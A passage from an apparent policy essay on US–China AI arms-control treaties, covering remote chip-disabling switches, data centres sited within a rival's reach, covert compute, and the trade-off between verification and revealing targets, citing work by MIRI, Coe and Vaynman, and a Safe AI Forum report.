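A treaty could reduce the gain from cheating by giving each country a switch that permanently disables the other's new chips. It could also require new data centres to be built where the rival can destroy them without attacking their owner's territory. 80,000 Hours reports the example of American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. MIRI mentions both ideas as possible additions to its draft, along with chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

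None of this would affect hidden chips. If the world in Plan A's scenario cut its computing power from 60 billion H100e in 2034 back to the original 200 million, the covert project's share of the total would rise 300-fold, from 0.0008% to 0.25%. A's secret models and know-how would also survive. Reversibility mainly removes the advantage A could gain by seizing declared data centres or racing openly, but it leaves the lead A has already built in secret.

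It could also make an attack more tempting. If B could win by disabling data centres, while destroying only 2% of what the rivals share instead of 20%, a shift in power of just over 2 percentage points would provoke an attack under Powell's condition, down from 25. An attack that kills nobody is less likely to escalate, but a government may be more willing to order it for the same reason.

However, B would lose its own new data centres too. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario describes this as a stalemate in which either country can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts the destruction of its own. That would be very expensive, because by 2036–37 in the scenario only 8% of Americans have paid work and much of the population lives on a dividend from an economy run by AI. An American president would hesitate to shut that economy down over a suspected covert project. This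 makes a rash attack less likely, but it also makes the threat to retaliate for a small breach hard to believe. The critic also complains that Plan A doesn't explain how the two governments would make decisions, and a state that might lose most of its economy would surely want to know who decides that the deal has failed.

The balance depends on both sides keeping the ability to retaliate. If A's secret model could disable B's switch, A could shut down B's data centres and keep its own running. A power line or a building in a third country may be harder to tamper with than software, but it brings in another government, which, as Friedman points out, has interests of its own. Mongolia might refuse to host a target, side with one of the rivals, or try to seize the chips itself.

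### How much can each side let the other see?

Almost all of these terms require each state to reveal more to its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough for B to be confident that A is complying, but what B learns may also help it attack A. An agreement is possible only if A can safely allow as much monitoring as B needs. They find evidence of this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. In their appendix, the main results also hold when both sides can build weapons.

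A chip register that shows A is complying would also give B a very good list of targets. In the earlier example, A lost about seven months of progress if B could find and destroy half of A's chips. If the register located 98.5% of them, the share that Plan A expects inspectors to trace, an attack could set A back 21 months.

A would give away less than this suggests if B already knew where the largest data centres were, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies probably do. The register would then reveal mostly smaller and military sites, which A has the most reason to object to disclosing.

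Research on dual-use technology suggests that AI is a hard case for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is most difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then must inspect many sites closely, and each visit may reveal information unrelated to the agreement.

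One possible solution is to check only a few specific claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the parties decide exactly what outsiders may verify, and keep model weights, training data and unrelated details of their infrastructure secret. A data centre's operator might prove, for example, that its chips ran existing models all month and trained no new ones. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for cryptographic methods that prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. These methods could make inspections of declared chips much less intrusive, but they can't prove that A has no undeclared chips.

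*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint report for the Safe AI Forum by researchers from China and the West, is the best indication of what both countries might accept. It discusses verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure, which it treats as complementary, and recommends that the countries turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It also recommends developing the tools in a way that both sides trust, which matters because either government might suspect that a monitoring device made by the other was built for spying.

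Shih and colleagues think that finding an arrangement both governments would accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and companies. Narrow checks on declared data centres therefore seem a more realistic start than switches controlled by a rival or inspections of military sites. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips and military uses of AI makes the talks vulnerable to disputes about access and relative advantage.
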